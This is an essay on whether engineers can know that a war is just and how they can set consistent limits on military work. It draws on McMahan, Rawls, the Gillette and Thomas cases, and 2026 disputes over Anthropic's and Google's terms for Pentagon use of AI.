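In *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, McMahan also looks for the safer course but reaches the opposite conclusion from Vitoria. He imagines a soldier whose country is in no danger but whose government sends him to fight thousands of miles away, for reasons that experts dispute. If he refuses and the war is just, he may let innocent people die whom he could have saved. If he fights and the war is unjust, he may intentionally kill innocent people. Someone else would probably take his place if he refused, so the results may not differ much. But because it is normally worse to kill innocent people than to fail to save them, McMahan concludes that the soldier should refuse if the evidence is evenly balanced.

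McMahan warns against exaggerating this argument. The soldier risks killing people he wrongly believes are not innocent, which would be less bad than killing people he knows are innocent.

The evidence may also be less balanced than it looks. McMahan argues that a war can't be just on both sides but can be unjust on both, so fewer than half of the sides in past wars can have fought justly. For example, if eight wars in ten had one just side and the other two had none, only 8 of the 20 sides fought justly. People also tend to think their own side is right, so a soldier should be suspicious of his feeling that his war is just. A soldier who concludes that his own country is in the wrong has probably needed strong evidence. Ruth should check that this applies to her, because if all her friends despise the government, she may need very little evidence to condemn its war.

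McMahan thinks Vitoria's fear of leaving the country defenceless is misplaced. When a war of national defence is just, that is almost always obvious, and it is hard to find a just defensive war that a country lost because too many soldiers had conscientious doubts. Ryan objects that George Washington and Abraham Lincoln struggled to keep enough soldiers in wars that were presumably worth fighting. But people leave armies because they are tired, frightened or needed at home, so these shortages don't show that moral doubt caused them.

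McMahan accepts that his presumption against fighting is weaker when a country is defending itself. It is weaker still for work that can only protect people. If Ruth wrongly turns down the missile-defence job, people in her city may die. If she wrongly takes it, the interceptors may protect an airfield that bombers use in an unjust war, but they will mostly protect people who have a right to be safe. Her doubts about the war abroad therefore count heavily against the targeting job and only slightly against the missile-defence job.

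### What an official assurance is worth

McMahan writes that soldiers usually defer to their government, partly because they assume it must know much more than they do. It probably does, but to learn anything from its assurances that a war is just, they also need to consider how often it would say the same about an unjust war.

Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a war is just before anyone has heard from the government. The government always calls its war just when it is, and does so nine times in ten when it isn't. That second figure is invented, but it fits Vitoria's remark that princes nearly always believe in their cause. Out of 100 such wars, the government will call all 40 just ones just, along with 54 of the 60 unjust ones. The chance that a war is just, given that the government says so, is

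40 ÷ (40 + 54) ≈ 0.43

So the government's word raises the figure by only about three percentage points, even if its intelligence is perfect.

Now suppose an independent panel examines the same wars. It approves 90 per cent of the just ones, which is 36, and 30 per cent of the unjust ones, which is 18. The chance that a war it approves is just is

36 ÷ (36 + 18) ≈ 0.67

The panel wrongly rejects four just wars, while the government rejects none of them. But the panel's approval is much better evidence that a war is just, because the panel rejects most of the unjust ones. Its rejection is even stronger evidence that a war is unjust, since only four of the 46 wars it rejects, or about 9 per cent, are just.

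McMahan's asymmetry can be added to the calculation. Let p be the chance that the war is just, and suppose that wrongly taking part is n times as bad as wrongly staying out. Taking part is then the better bet only if

p > n × (1 − p), which means p > n ÷ (n + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p must be above 0.5, so the government's word isn't enough. If wrongly taking part is twice as bad, p must be above 0.67, and the panel's approval leaves the choice evenly balanced. If it is five times as bad, p must be above 0.83. A second, equally reliable panel that approved the war independently would raise p to about 0.86. But if both panels relied on the same secret file, they might make the same mistake, so the second approval would add much less.

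Deference to an institution therefore makes sense only if it is good at telling just wars from unjust ones and willing to reject the unjust ones. Its members should gain nothing from the war, see the evidence and hear the other side's case. Outsiders can most easily check whether the members have ever rejected a war. The institution's record also matters to Estlund's argument, because a process that approves nine in ten unjust wars is hardly an honest and competent effort to avoid them.

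McMahan has proposed an international tribunal of impartial experts to advise soldiers. Ryan welcomes the idea but thinks the tribunal would sometimes be wrong too. No doubt it would, but the invented panel is still far more useful than the government's word, even though it approves nearly a third of unjust wars.

### How an engineer's position differs

A soldier may have only a few hours to decide, and may go to prison if he refuses. States rarely conscript engineers to write software, so Ruth can spend weeks reading about the war, and would lose only a salary if she turned the targeting firm down. Haste and fear could excuse a soldier for misjudging the war, but they would do little to excuse her. McMahan also argues that when more is at stake, a person needs better grounds for a false belief to excuse what they do. A programmer's work could affect thousands of strikes, even if she never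 sees a battlefield and feels that little depends on her.

In another way, an engineer's decision is harder than a soldier's, because a soldier usually knows which war he is going to. A system she starts work on today may enter service in six years, under a different government, in a war that nobody has yet thought of. McMahan writes in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers* that people who enlist commit themselves to becoming "weapons controlled by others whose purposes cannot be reliably predicted". The engineer can't predict how others will use the weapons she makes either.

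An engineer who cannot judge a particular war can still judge the institutions that will decide whether to fight it. Suppose 100 opportunities for war arise over many years, and 40 of the wars would be just. A government that approves all the just ones and nine in ten of the others will fight 54 unjust wars. If it fights only the wars that the panel approves, it will fight 18 unjust wars, but it will also stay out of four just ones. An engineer who knows nothing about any of these wars has much better reason to build for a government that follows the panel. McMahan similarly says that a soldier in Norway takes less moral risk by obeying an order to fight than a soldier in the United States does. He points out that American governments misled the public about Vietnam, Nicaragua and Iraq, a history that engineers can also consider before they choose an employer.

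### Working without seeing the uses

Governments sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. If spies discover that a neighbour is planning an attack, publishing the evidence may expose the spies. A justified preventive war and a dishonest one could therefore look the same to Ruth. The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that her government is lying, but secret evidence can't do much to reassure her. It would help if opposition politicians had examined the evidence and said it supported the war, since they could have gained from saying it didn't.

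Secret documents also can't settle every doubt. In *Ours to question why*, Fabre separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what is right. A satellite picture may show troops near a border without showing whether they will attack. Better intelligence might resolve that question, but it can't determine how many civilian deaths are too many. Ministers have no special knowledge of such moral questions, so Ruth has less reason to defer to them there.

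The uses of a product may be secret as well. At the cloud firm, Ruth might improve a search tool without learning that analysts use it to choose targets. To address this, the firm could let a few employees with security clearance inspect the uses and stop those that break its rules. They could tell Ruth only whether they were satisfied, not what they had seen, so she would have to judge them as she would judge the panel. She could ask who appoints them, whether they see everything, and whether they have ever stopped anything. If they never have, she would need to know more about them before relying on their word, because the uses may all have been acceptable or the inspectors may approve whatever they see.

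Sometimes the engineer has information that the officials don't. Estlund limits his recent defence of obedience to cases in which the authorities have already considered whatever relevant evidence the soldier has. Suppose tests at the targeting firm show that the system mistakes one clinic in fifty for a barracks, and no one has told the air force. Its officers' approval is worth very little, however honest they are. An engineer who knows about the tests should make sure the officers do too, and until then she can't assume that they have taken the error into account.

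Not knowing how the armed forces use a product is a weaker excuse for someone who agreed in advance not to know. If the cloud firm told Ruth before she joined that neither she nor anyone independent of the forces would ever learn what they did with her work, she would be choosing to risk other people's lives by joining. She might still reasonably accept that risk for payroll software. For a tool that helps to choose targets in a war she already doubts, she should turn the job down unless someone she has good reason to trust can see how the air force uses it and stop wrongful uses.

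## When personal limits on military work are consistent

Suppose Ruth takes the missile-defence job, turns down the targeting firm, and tells the cloud firm that she would have joined only if it kept her off work for air force intelligence. A colleague calls this inconsistent. He says she should refuse all military work if it is wrong, and none if it isn't.

He assumes that her only possible reason for refusing is that the work is military. Ruth's actual reason is that she doesn't want to help kill people who have a right not to be killed, and this applies to some military work and not to the rest. Still, people who call a limit inconsistent may be making any of three demands:

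- Treat like cases alike. An engineer who won't help her own air force bomb a city, but would help an ally bomb one for the same reasons, fails this demand.
- Hold to the limit when it costs something. An engineer who refuses targeting work until a firm offers to double her salary fails this one.
- Have a reason that explains where the limit falls. "I won't work on weapons that are painted green" fails, even if the engineer refuses every green weapon and loses three jobs over it.

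Giving in under pressure is weak evidence that a limit was wrong, because the person may have been right to set it but too poor or frightened to keep it. Changing one's answer in response to new facts is different from giving in. If Ruth learned that the country her government is bombing had been about to attack, she could take the targeting job without breaking her limit, though her friends might doubt her motives if she learned this in the same week as the pay offer.

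A consistent limit can still be bad. A man who believes the strong should rule, and who makes sacrifices to help every aggressor equally, meets all three demands. Checking for consistency helps people find mistakes in their own limits, but they still need the arguments about war to judge whether a limit is right.

### Refusing some wars and not others

Kemp (2022) describes general conscientious objection as the practical implication of absolute pacifism, and selective objection as the practical implication of just war theory. This seems right, because someone who believes that only some wars are just would not be acting on her view if she treated all wars the same.

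Rawls (1999) gives a well-known defence of selective refusal in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines representatives of different nations choosing principles for relations between states, without knowing how strong their own nation is. He thinks they would choose the familiar principles that nations may settle their own affairs, may defend themselves, and must keep their treaties, except agreements to join in an unjustified attack. A just state wouldn't fight for territory, economic gain or glory.

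Rawls then considers conscription in a democracy. He argues that it interferes so drastically with liberty that only the defence of liberty, whether the citizens' own or other people's, can justify it. So a citizen may refuse to serve if it is clear enough that the war is for economic advantage or national power. The citizen may also refuse if the army regularly breaks the rules on how to fight, since once in uniform he may be unable to resist an order to break them himself. Rawls thinks the citizen may have a duty as well as a right to refuse if the war's aims are dubious enough and such orders are likely enough.

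The refuser bases his argument on the same theory of justice that underlies the constitution, rather than on religion or private feeling, so he is asking the state to keep to its own standards. Ruth's case is easier than the conscript's because she has no legal duty to set aside. But Rawls's condition that the injustice be evident still applies, and Ruth only suspects that the war is about territory.

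Rawls also explains why governments tolerate pacifists more readily than selective objectors. Borrowing a comparison from Walzer, he writes that refusing all war challenges the state no more than the celibacy of priests challenges marriage. Someone who refuses a particular war is telling the government that it is in the wrong, and if enough people do this, the war may have to stop. Rawls counts this in favour of selective refusal, because states often have predatory aims and people tend to defer to the state.

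He adds that large and powerful states may be so likely to fight unjustly that a person should refuse military service altogether for the foreseeable future. He calls this form of contingent pacifism "a perfectly reasonable position". The philosopher Larry May has since defended contingent pacifism in a book. His paper *Contingent Pacifism and the Moral Risks of Participating in War* stresses that soldiers often find it hard to tell what kind of war they are fighting.

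*Contingent Pacifism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book of that name, suggests that contingent pacifists and most other people disagree about how many wars are just, and not obviously about any principle. Suppose, for illustration, that someone correctly judges whether a war is just in four cases out of five. Out of 20 wars, she will misjudge about four. If only one of the 20 is just, she would make only one mistake by refusing them all, so she would do better to adopt that policy. If ten are just, she would make ten mistakes by refusing them all, so she should judge each war separately.

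In *Pacifism and moral theory*, McMahan argues against contingent pacifism. He describes one version as based on the risk that virtually everyone a soldier might kill is innocent. Another holds that no cause is important enough to justify the large-scale killing of civilians that war unavoidably involves. Both versions object to killing, so a contingent pacifist could consistently refuse to build targeting systems for any war now in prospect and still build interceptors to protect a city.

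### Gillette and Negre

In 1971, the year Rawls's book first appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected selective objection in *Gillette v. United States; Negre v. Larsen*. The draft law exempted people whose religious training and belief made them conscientiously opposed to "participation in war in any form". Guy Gillette was willing to fight in a war of national defence or for the United Nations, but he refused to report for service during the Vietnam War, which he thought unjust. Louis Negre, a Catholic, let the army train him and waited to hear its reasons for the war before deciding, then refused to go to Vietnam. Nobody doubted that either man was sincere, but the Court ruled against both by eight votes to one.

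Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, read the statute as covering only people who object to all war. He thought Congress had good reasons for that limit. When the state drafts some men and not others, it has to decide fairly "who serves when not all serve". Objections to a particular war can rest on almost anything, and officials would struggle to separate conscience from ordinary disagreement with policy. Such objections can also lapse when events change. If two men had the same objection, the more articulate or better educated one might be exempted while the other had to serve.

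These are serious reasons, but they concern how to run a draft, not whether Gillette's position was coherent. Marshall said that Congress could reasonably have chosen to exempt men like him. A footnote in the full opinion, available on FindLaw, lists what such objections may depend on, including whether the war is defensive, whether the army uses its weapons humanely, and whether the likely benefits outweigh the harms. Much of this list resembles the standard criteria for a just war. Selective objections can lapse, but that doesn't count against them morally, because a judgment about a war ought to change if the war changes.

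Marshall also asked why objecting to one war should excuse a man from all military service, including work only remotely connected to that war. This is a good question, because both men had asked to be excused from every military duty and so needed a reason that covered all of them. A lower-court judge suggested that Negre would be aiding the war even if he served inside the United States. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's argument transcript, Negre's lawyer relied on the traditional distinction between proximate and remote participation. That distinction would have supported a narrower request, to be kept out of Vietnam and away from work that directly supplied the fighting there.

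Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought the First Amendment protects conscience as well as religion, and that "the welfare of the single human soul" was the real test of whether the amendment still had force. In Negre's case, he pointed out that Catholic teaching requires believers to fight in just wars and forbids them to fight in unjust ones, so the law in effect penalised Negre for following it. In a footnote, he quoted a student who had asked a group of senators whether they would have let the army draft them if America had entered the Second World War on Hitler's side, and anyone who answers no to that question is a selective objector in principle.

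Forty years later, Clifford (2011) found in *Legalizing Selective Conscientious Objection* that most nations still made no legal provision for objecting to particular wars. McMahan wants soldiers to have that option. A respondent to him in Boston Review warns that more than a few might claim an objection just to leave the battlefield. That risk gives the state some reason to test claims, perhaps by requiring equally hard service elsewhere. The risk has little bearing on Ruth, since nobody has to serve in her place if she turns down a job.

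### Steel and tank turrets

Ten years after *Gillette*, the Court was much more accommodating to a factory worker. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel for a company in Indiana. When his foundry closed, the company moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. The company's other remaining departments all made weapons too, so he asked to be laid off. The company refused, he quit, and Indiana denied him unemployment benefits.

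Thomas testified that he could in good conscience make steel that someone else later turned into weapons, because he wouldn't be "a direct party" to that. Indiana's supreme court thought this was inconsistent with his refusal to make turrets. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that "Thomas drew a line" and that it wasn't for judges to call the line unreasonable. Religious beliefs don't have to be logical or consistent to receive legal protection. Thomas had also consulted a friend of the same faith, who saw nothing wrong with making turrets. Burger didn't think courts should decide which of them had understood their religion correctly.

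The different results make some sense, because excusing Gillette would have sent another man to war, while paying Thomas cost the state a little money. The Court's restraint shows only that judges shouldn't assess Thomas's limit, not that it was a good one. An engineer does have to assess her own limit, because she has to decide whether to trust it.

Thomas's line between making turrets and making sheet steel is easy to defend. A man who makes turrets knows their one main use, whereas sheet steel has hundreds of uses and becomes part of a tank only after several other people have made decisions. The turret maker therefore contributes more to the tank and can better foresee how his work will be used.

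The line is also vague. Few people would say a foundry makes weapons if 2 per cent of its steel goes to tank factories, but at 95 per cent it would be part of the arms industry. The work changes character somewhere in between, though not at any exact percentage. A limit can therefore have a good reason behind it even if it has no precise edge. Two workers might stop at 30 and 50 per cent without either necessarily being mistaken.

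A vague limit does create a practical danger. If the foundry's share of military work rises by one percentage point a month, no single increase gives a worker much reason to leave, but after eight years he is making steel almost entirely for tanks. He can protect himself by setting a definite limit, such as a third of the foundry's work. The exact figure is partly arbitrary, like a voting age of 18, but he has a good reason to have one. He should choose it before the foundry reaches it, when he has less to gain from setting it higher.

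### Integrity and clean hands

Some people refuse work because of who they are or what they have committed themselves to. Kemp discusses refusals based on a personal vocation. A nurse who has devoted her life to healing might decline to fight in a war she thinks just, without believing that anyone else should decline. Ruth can't treat her refusal as a purely personal matter, because her reason is that the war wrongs its victims, whoever writes the software. To be consistent, she has to think that other engineers with the same evidence and choices should refuse too.

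Jessica Wolfendale makes a similar claim about soldiers in *Professional Integrity and Disobedience in the Military*, arguing that professionals have a duty not to let others use their expertise for what their profession condemns. A doctor who assists at torture sessions, for example, is a bad doctor, however the government justifies them. The military also calls itself a profession, and it claims special permission to kill because it serves an important moral good. But serving the state isn't good in itself, since states sometimes order terrible things. Wolfendale concludes that this claim makes sense only if soldiers' obedience depends on their orders being legal and moral. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse orders that break the rules of jus in bello, and she sees no reason to limit the duty to those orders.

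Wolfendale distinguishes this from conscientious objection, in which people appeal to personal values that conflict with their role. The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought officers should rarely put private conscience ahead of obedience. She answers that a refusal to fight an unjust war expresses professional conscience. She mentions the British chiefs of staff, who did not try to take over the government in 2003 but would not go to war in Iraq until the attorney general assured them, ten days beforehand, that the war was legal.

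Her argument fits engineers less well. Medicine exists to promote health, but engineering has no such single purpose, and engineers have always built fortresses as well as bridges. Professional codes commonly require engineers to protect public safety. Hiding a test in which the targeting system mistook clinics for barracks would violate that requirement, but designing an accurate weapon for an unjust war would not clearly do so. Engineers who refuse that work have to rely on the general morality of war, which binds them regardless of their profession.

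Critics may also say that integrity is self-indulgent, because an engineer who turns down a job that someone else will then do, as George the chemist would, avoids taking part but leaves the victims no better off. Whether this criticism is fair depends on who she is thinking about. A doctor who refuses to help a torturer is usually thinking about the prisoner, so it would be odd to call her self-indulgent.

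The objection does apply to people who care more about their own record than about the victims. Suppose the targeting firm asks Ruth for a week's help finding the fault that makes its system mistake clinics for barracks, and nobody else can find it. If the repair would save patients and have almost no other effect on the war, Ruth would be self-indulgent to refuse just so she could say she had never touched the system. But if the repair would also lead the air force to use the system twice as often, she could refuse for the victims' sake.

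### Anthropic's two limits

Companies set limits on military work too. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a statement about its dispute with the US Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense. The company already supplied the department with AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but it refused to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement. The department wanted contracts that permitted "any lawful use".

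According to the statement, the department threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and label it a "supply chain risk" if it held to these limits, and to use emergency production powers to make it drop the safeguards. The company said the threats did not change its position.

#### A limit that is meant to lapse

Anthropic doesn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. It writes that they "may prove critical for our national defense". But it also writes that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough to run them and that the oversight they would need doesn't exist yet. It offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. If that work succeeded and the oversight existed, Anthropic would no longer have a reason for the limit.

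A limit can be temporary and still consistent. A surgeon may refuse to use a new device until it passes its trials, but she should be able to say what would count as passing. The statement gives no figure for when the limit would be lifted. Without one, the company could relax the limit too early under pressure, or keep it for another reason it hasn't given.

The reason for the limit may also count against work that the limit allows. The company permits partially autonomous weapons, presumably because a person can catch the machine's mistakes. But if Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, it is also too unreliable to choose them for an officer who has ten seconds to approve each one.

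#### A limit that stops at the border

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is more lasting, because better AI would make the problem worse. The company argues that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. It calls doing this to a whole population "incompatible with democratic values", even where the law still allows it.

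Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protects only people in the United States, and the company says it supports lawful foreign intelligence. When someone reposted the company's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader from outside the United States asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everybody else was fine.

The company could reply that a government has special power over its own people. It can arrest them and interfere in their elections, and if it watches all of them, they may become too frightened to vote it out. This is a good reason for a strict rule at home, but it doesn't show that foreigners need no protection. An army may have to spy on enemy commanders, but it doesn't need a file on every inhabitant of a foreign city. Foreigners can't vote the American government out, and it may bomb them based on what it collects. If the company's underlying concern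 is individual liberty, the limit is too narrow. The limit is about right for protecting American democracy, but the company would still need to say what it thinks it owes everyone else.

Neither of Anthropic's limits depends on whether a war is just. The company says it has never objected to a particular military operation, and it leaves military decisions to the government. An engineer there who doubted one of her country's wars would need a further limit of her own.

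### Whether reliability could ever be enough

When Anthropic went to court over the government's response, fourteen scholars filed a brief supporting the company as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They agree with both of Anthropic's limits but give a different reason for the one on weapons. Jus in bello requires someone to judge whether a target is a combatant and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The scholars say that only a human can make these judgments, because they take practical wisdom, which is more than pattern matching. They conclude that even perfectly reliable autonomous weapons can never satisfy jus in bello.

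This limit doesn't need a reliability figure and won't lapse, but it is hard to say when the human judgment has to happen. A submarine captain who fires a homing torpedo at a warship makes his judgment before he fires, and the torpedo then finds the ship. A commander who sends a robot into an empty desert for an hour to destroy tanks has also made a judgment. The theologians could answer that a tank crew might surrender during that hour, or refugees might arrive. This answer is very strong in a town and much weaker in the middle of an ocean. Their reason supports a broad limit on autonomous weapons but doesn't show that every such weapon breaks the rules by definition.

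They also oppose mass surveillance because they think it violates human dignity by treating people's relationships as a source of data. Their brief discusses only domestic surveillance, but foreigners have the same dignity, so this reason would support a wider limit than Anthropic's.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller use just war theory to defend autonomous weapons against an objection from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagines such a weapon bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that nobody would be responsible, because the designers built the weapon to act in ways they couldn't predict, the commander couldn't control it, and no one can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller reply that a warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill, although he doesn't control every shot. Likewise, those who send out a machine that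 isn't competent to fight are responsible for what it does.

Simpson and Müller compare simpler machines to a bridge. Suppose engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. The deaths are tragic, but nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. The important question about autonomous weapons is therefore what standard they must meet. Simpson and Müller propose that the weapons must expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and that this risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

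A critic might say that this is unfair, since robots take one side's soldiers out of danger and leave the other side's civilians in it. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected:

| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
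| Sacrificing some | Risk falls to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and rises to 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | Risk disappears for 10 million people and falls to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

Sacrificing some people seems wrong, even though it saves more lives than the equal reduction, because it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of others. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think robots that met their conditions would also make everyone safer, with soldiers benefiting more than civilians.

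This is a good answer if the number of attacks stays the same, but that number might rise. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill two civilians in each of 100 operations, or 200 in all. If robots killed only one per operation, but the government launched 300 operations because its own soldiers were safe, 300 civilians would die. Simpson and Müller favour regulating such weapons rather than banning them, but they acknowledge that the weapons may make war too likely, and they present their conditions as necessary rather than sufficient.

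Anthropic could use their conditions to make its temporary limit more definite. If human soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 4 per cent of attacks, a weapon that did so in 3 per cent would be an improvement, but it would meet both conditions only if nobody could feasibly do better. The theologians mention in their brief that Waymo, the self-driving car company, expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. By that standard, the weapon's rate would have to be 0.4 per cent or lower. The limit could last two years or twenty, depending on the figure chosen.

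An engineer could accept everything Simpson and Müller say and still refuse to build these weapons for a war she thinks unjust. For simplicity, they assume that soldiers are legitimate targets and civilians aren't. On the revisionist view, an invader's robot that never hit a civilian would still wrong the soldiers it killed.

### Testing a limit on three jobs

An engineer can test her own limit with three questions:

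1. What is my reason, stated without naming a company or a product?
2. Does the reason forbid anything I would accept, or allow anything I would refuse?
3. What would change my answer, and would money be enough?

Ruth might reason, "I won't give substantial help to killing in a war that I have good grounds to think unjust." This reason allows her to take the missile-defence job while the interceptors protect cities. If the firm moved her to a team protecting the airfield that the bombers use, the same reason could count against the work, even though the interceptors would be identical. She wouldn't have noticed the difference if she had settled for the simpler rule that defensive weapons are fine.

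If her grounds for doubting the war are good enough, she should refuse the targeting job. For the same reason, she should refuse the same job at a more prestigious firm, or for an ally fighting the same war. Her answer should change if independent investigators found that an attack had been coming, or if the war ended and the firm limited the system to defending her country's territory. She should write these conditions down before the firm improves its offer. If she later wants to add another, she can ask whether she would have thought of it at the original salary.

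At the cloud firm, her reason for the limit means she can work on a database that every customer uses but can't adapt the AI model to read the air force's surveillance images. The search tool that hospitals use, and that military analysts also like, is somewhere in between. She could decide in advance to leave any team that gets more than a third of its requests from the armed forces, though a quarter would be just as reasonable. But if the figure reaches 40 per cent and she stays because she likes her teammates, she is no longer keeping to her limit.

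## Ways of refusing military work and what they have achieved

Suppose Ruth joined the cloud firm, and her manager now asks her to adapt the firm's AI model to read the air force's surveillance images. Her limit rules this out if she has good grounds to think the war unjust, but she still has to decide how to refuse. She could quietly ask for a different task, or resign and tell a newspaper why.

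The best way for an engineer to refuse military work depends on what she wants to achieve. She may want to avoid taking part in a wrong, to prevent some of it, or to protest so that other people hear that it is wrong. If she changes teams without giving a reason, she avoids taking part but makes no protest, and if a colleague takes over her work the next day, she prevents almost nothing.

| Form of refusal | Usual cost | What it can change | Aim it serves best |
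|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | Friction with a manager, perhaps a lost promotion | Who does the task, and sometimes how soon | Clean hands |
| Changing teams | Less interesting work, or expertise that goes to waste | The engineer's own contribution | Clean hands |
| Asking for contract limits | Months of effort, and the sale if the customer says no | What the customer may do with the product | Prevention |
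| Petitioning | Little for each signer, more for the organisers | Company policy, if managers fear losing staff | Protest, sometimes prevention |
| Resigning | A salary and any influence inside the firm | Little, unless the engineer is hard to replace | Clean hands and protest |
| A company declining a sale | Revenue, and possibly retaliation | Whether the customer gets this product | Clean hands, and prevention if rivals also refuse |

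### Declining a task or changing teams

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers has considered a case much like Ruth's. In *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, Engineer Z works for a firm that designs equipment for moving and loading live shells, bombs and missiles. The equipment makes accidents less likely and lets soldiers load weapons faster. Z tells the firm's leaders that Z will finish the project but would then like to join a team that doesn't work on munitions.

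The board thinks engineers may ethically work on protecting soldiers from accidents, and may also refuse on grounds of conscience to make weapons more effective at killing. It cites an earlier opinion in which it called following one's conscience a fundamental human right that no civil or military authority can take away. But the board expects that Z will have to resign if the firm can't find Z other work, so Z has no strong claim to keep the job.

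The board gives less guidance on whether an engineer ought to refuse, and it says in a footnote that it isn't judging the ethics of war. It also approves of Z finishing the project, because engineers should be faithful agents of their employers. That is reasonable if Z merely dislikes munitions work. But if the army is about to use the equipment in an unjust war, finishing it may be the largest contribution Z could make to that war.

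The board also suggests that Z might save more lives by staying on the project. It draws on an earlier case in which a trainee refused to design a wasteful irrigation system for a resort in a dry region. The board thought the trainee could do more good by proposing a better system. The comparison is weak, because a better irrigation system uses less water, while a safer loading machine does nothing for the people being bombed.

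The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for people like Ruth, asks more of its members in one respect. Its 2018 code requires people who intentionally build harm into a system to make sure the harm is ethically justified. A targeting system harms people by design, so a programmer who follows this code can't leave it entirely to her customer to judge whether a war is just.

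### The Maven protest and the pledge that followed

A firm can replace one engineer who declines a task much more easily than it can replace thousands. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its work on Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

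Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. This was less than the letter had asked for, since Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity and training. The principles also led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a July 2026 essay by the former Google researcher Alex Turner.

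The Maven protest is good evidence that petitions can work. Each signer risked fairly little, and together they changed what Google was willing to sell. They didn't stop Maven, because Palantir and other contractors continued it. Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them.

The protest still affected Google's relationship with the Pentagon after the pledge ended. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 and they worried it might back out again.

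Surveys are better evidence than petitions of what most engineers think, because the number of people who sign a petition can differ from the number who agree with it. The best-known surveys, however, are several years old. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed fellow researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics software. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page published a survey of 160 American AI professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Most were positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, and they were more willing if a project had humanitarian uses.

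Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine, the latest war in Gaza and the contract disputes of 2026, so they can't show how engineers feel now. They suggest that many people in the field already accepted some military work and rejected other kinds, as Ruth does.

### Google's agreement of April 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner, who worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried to stop Google from agreeing. He had first campaigned against Google's sales to immigration agencies, after federal officers shot and killed at least two people in January.

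Turner reasoned that losing a hundred ordinary research engineers would matter much less to Google than losing a few stars. So he wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking him to do everything he could to stop a deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. About 250 employees signed within a day or two. In March Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The *New York Times* reported that the brief added to officials' doubts about Google.

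Turner also used his own time to write a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon as an alternative. It had two main limits:

- Google's AI would not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each attack.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already specific subjects of an investigation, whatever their nationality.

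The framework allowed missile defence and logistics, so someone with Ruth's views could have supported it. To enforce it, a neutral auditor would check how the armed forces used the product. Seven senior employees would review contracts, and Google's AI staff would learn from a yearly report if executives had overruled the reviewers. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal advice behind the customer's intended uses.

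Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. Turner says they never did. In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Within days, news outlets reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

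The reported contract says that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says that Google has no right to veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner reads "should not" as a non-binding wish.

Google's managers defended the agreement, telling staff that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis told an interviewer that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He said the company's principles hadn't changed, because they had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

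Hassabis has a reasonable argument for working with democratic governments, but it supports a contract with firm limits at least as well as one without them. His test is also hard to apply to this agreement because, as Turner points out, Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of uses it doesn't know about. Google also changed its principles substantially by removing the 2018 list of things it would not do.

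Google still turns down some military projects. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, saw records of an internal ethics review, but Google's official reason was a lack of resources. The withdrawal kept Google out of the project, but it was not a protest, because the company did not publicly state a moral objection.

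### Two resignations with different reasons

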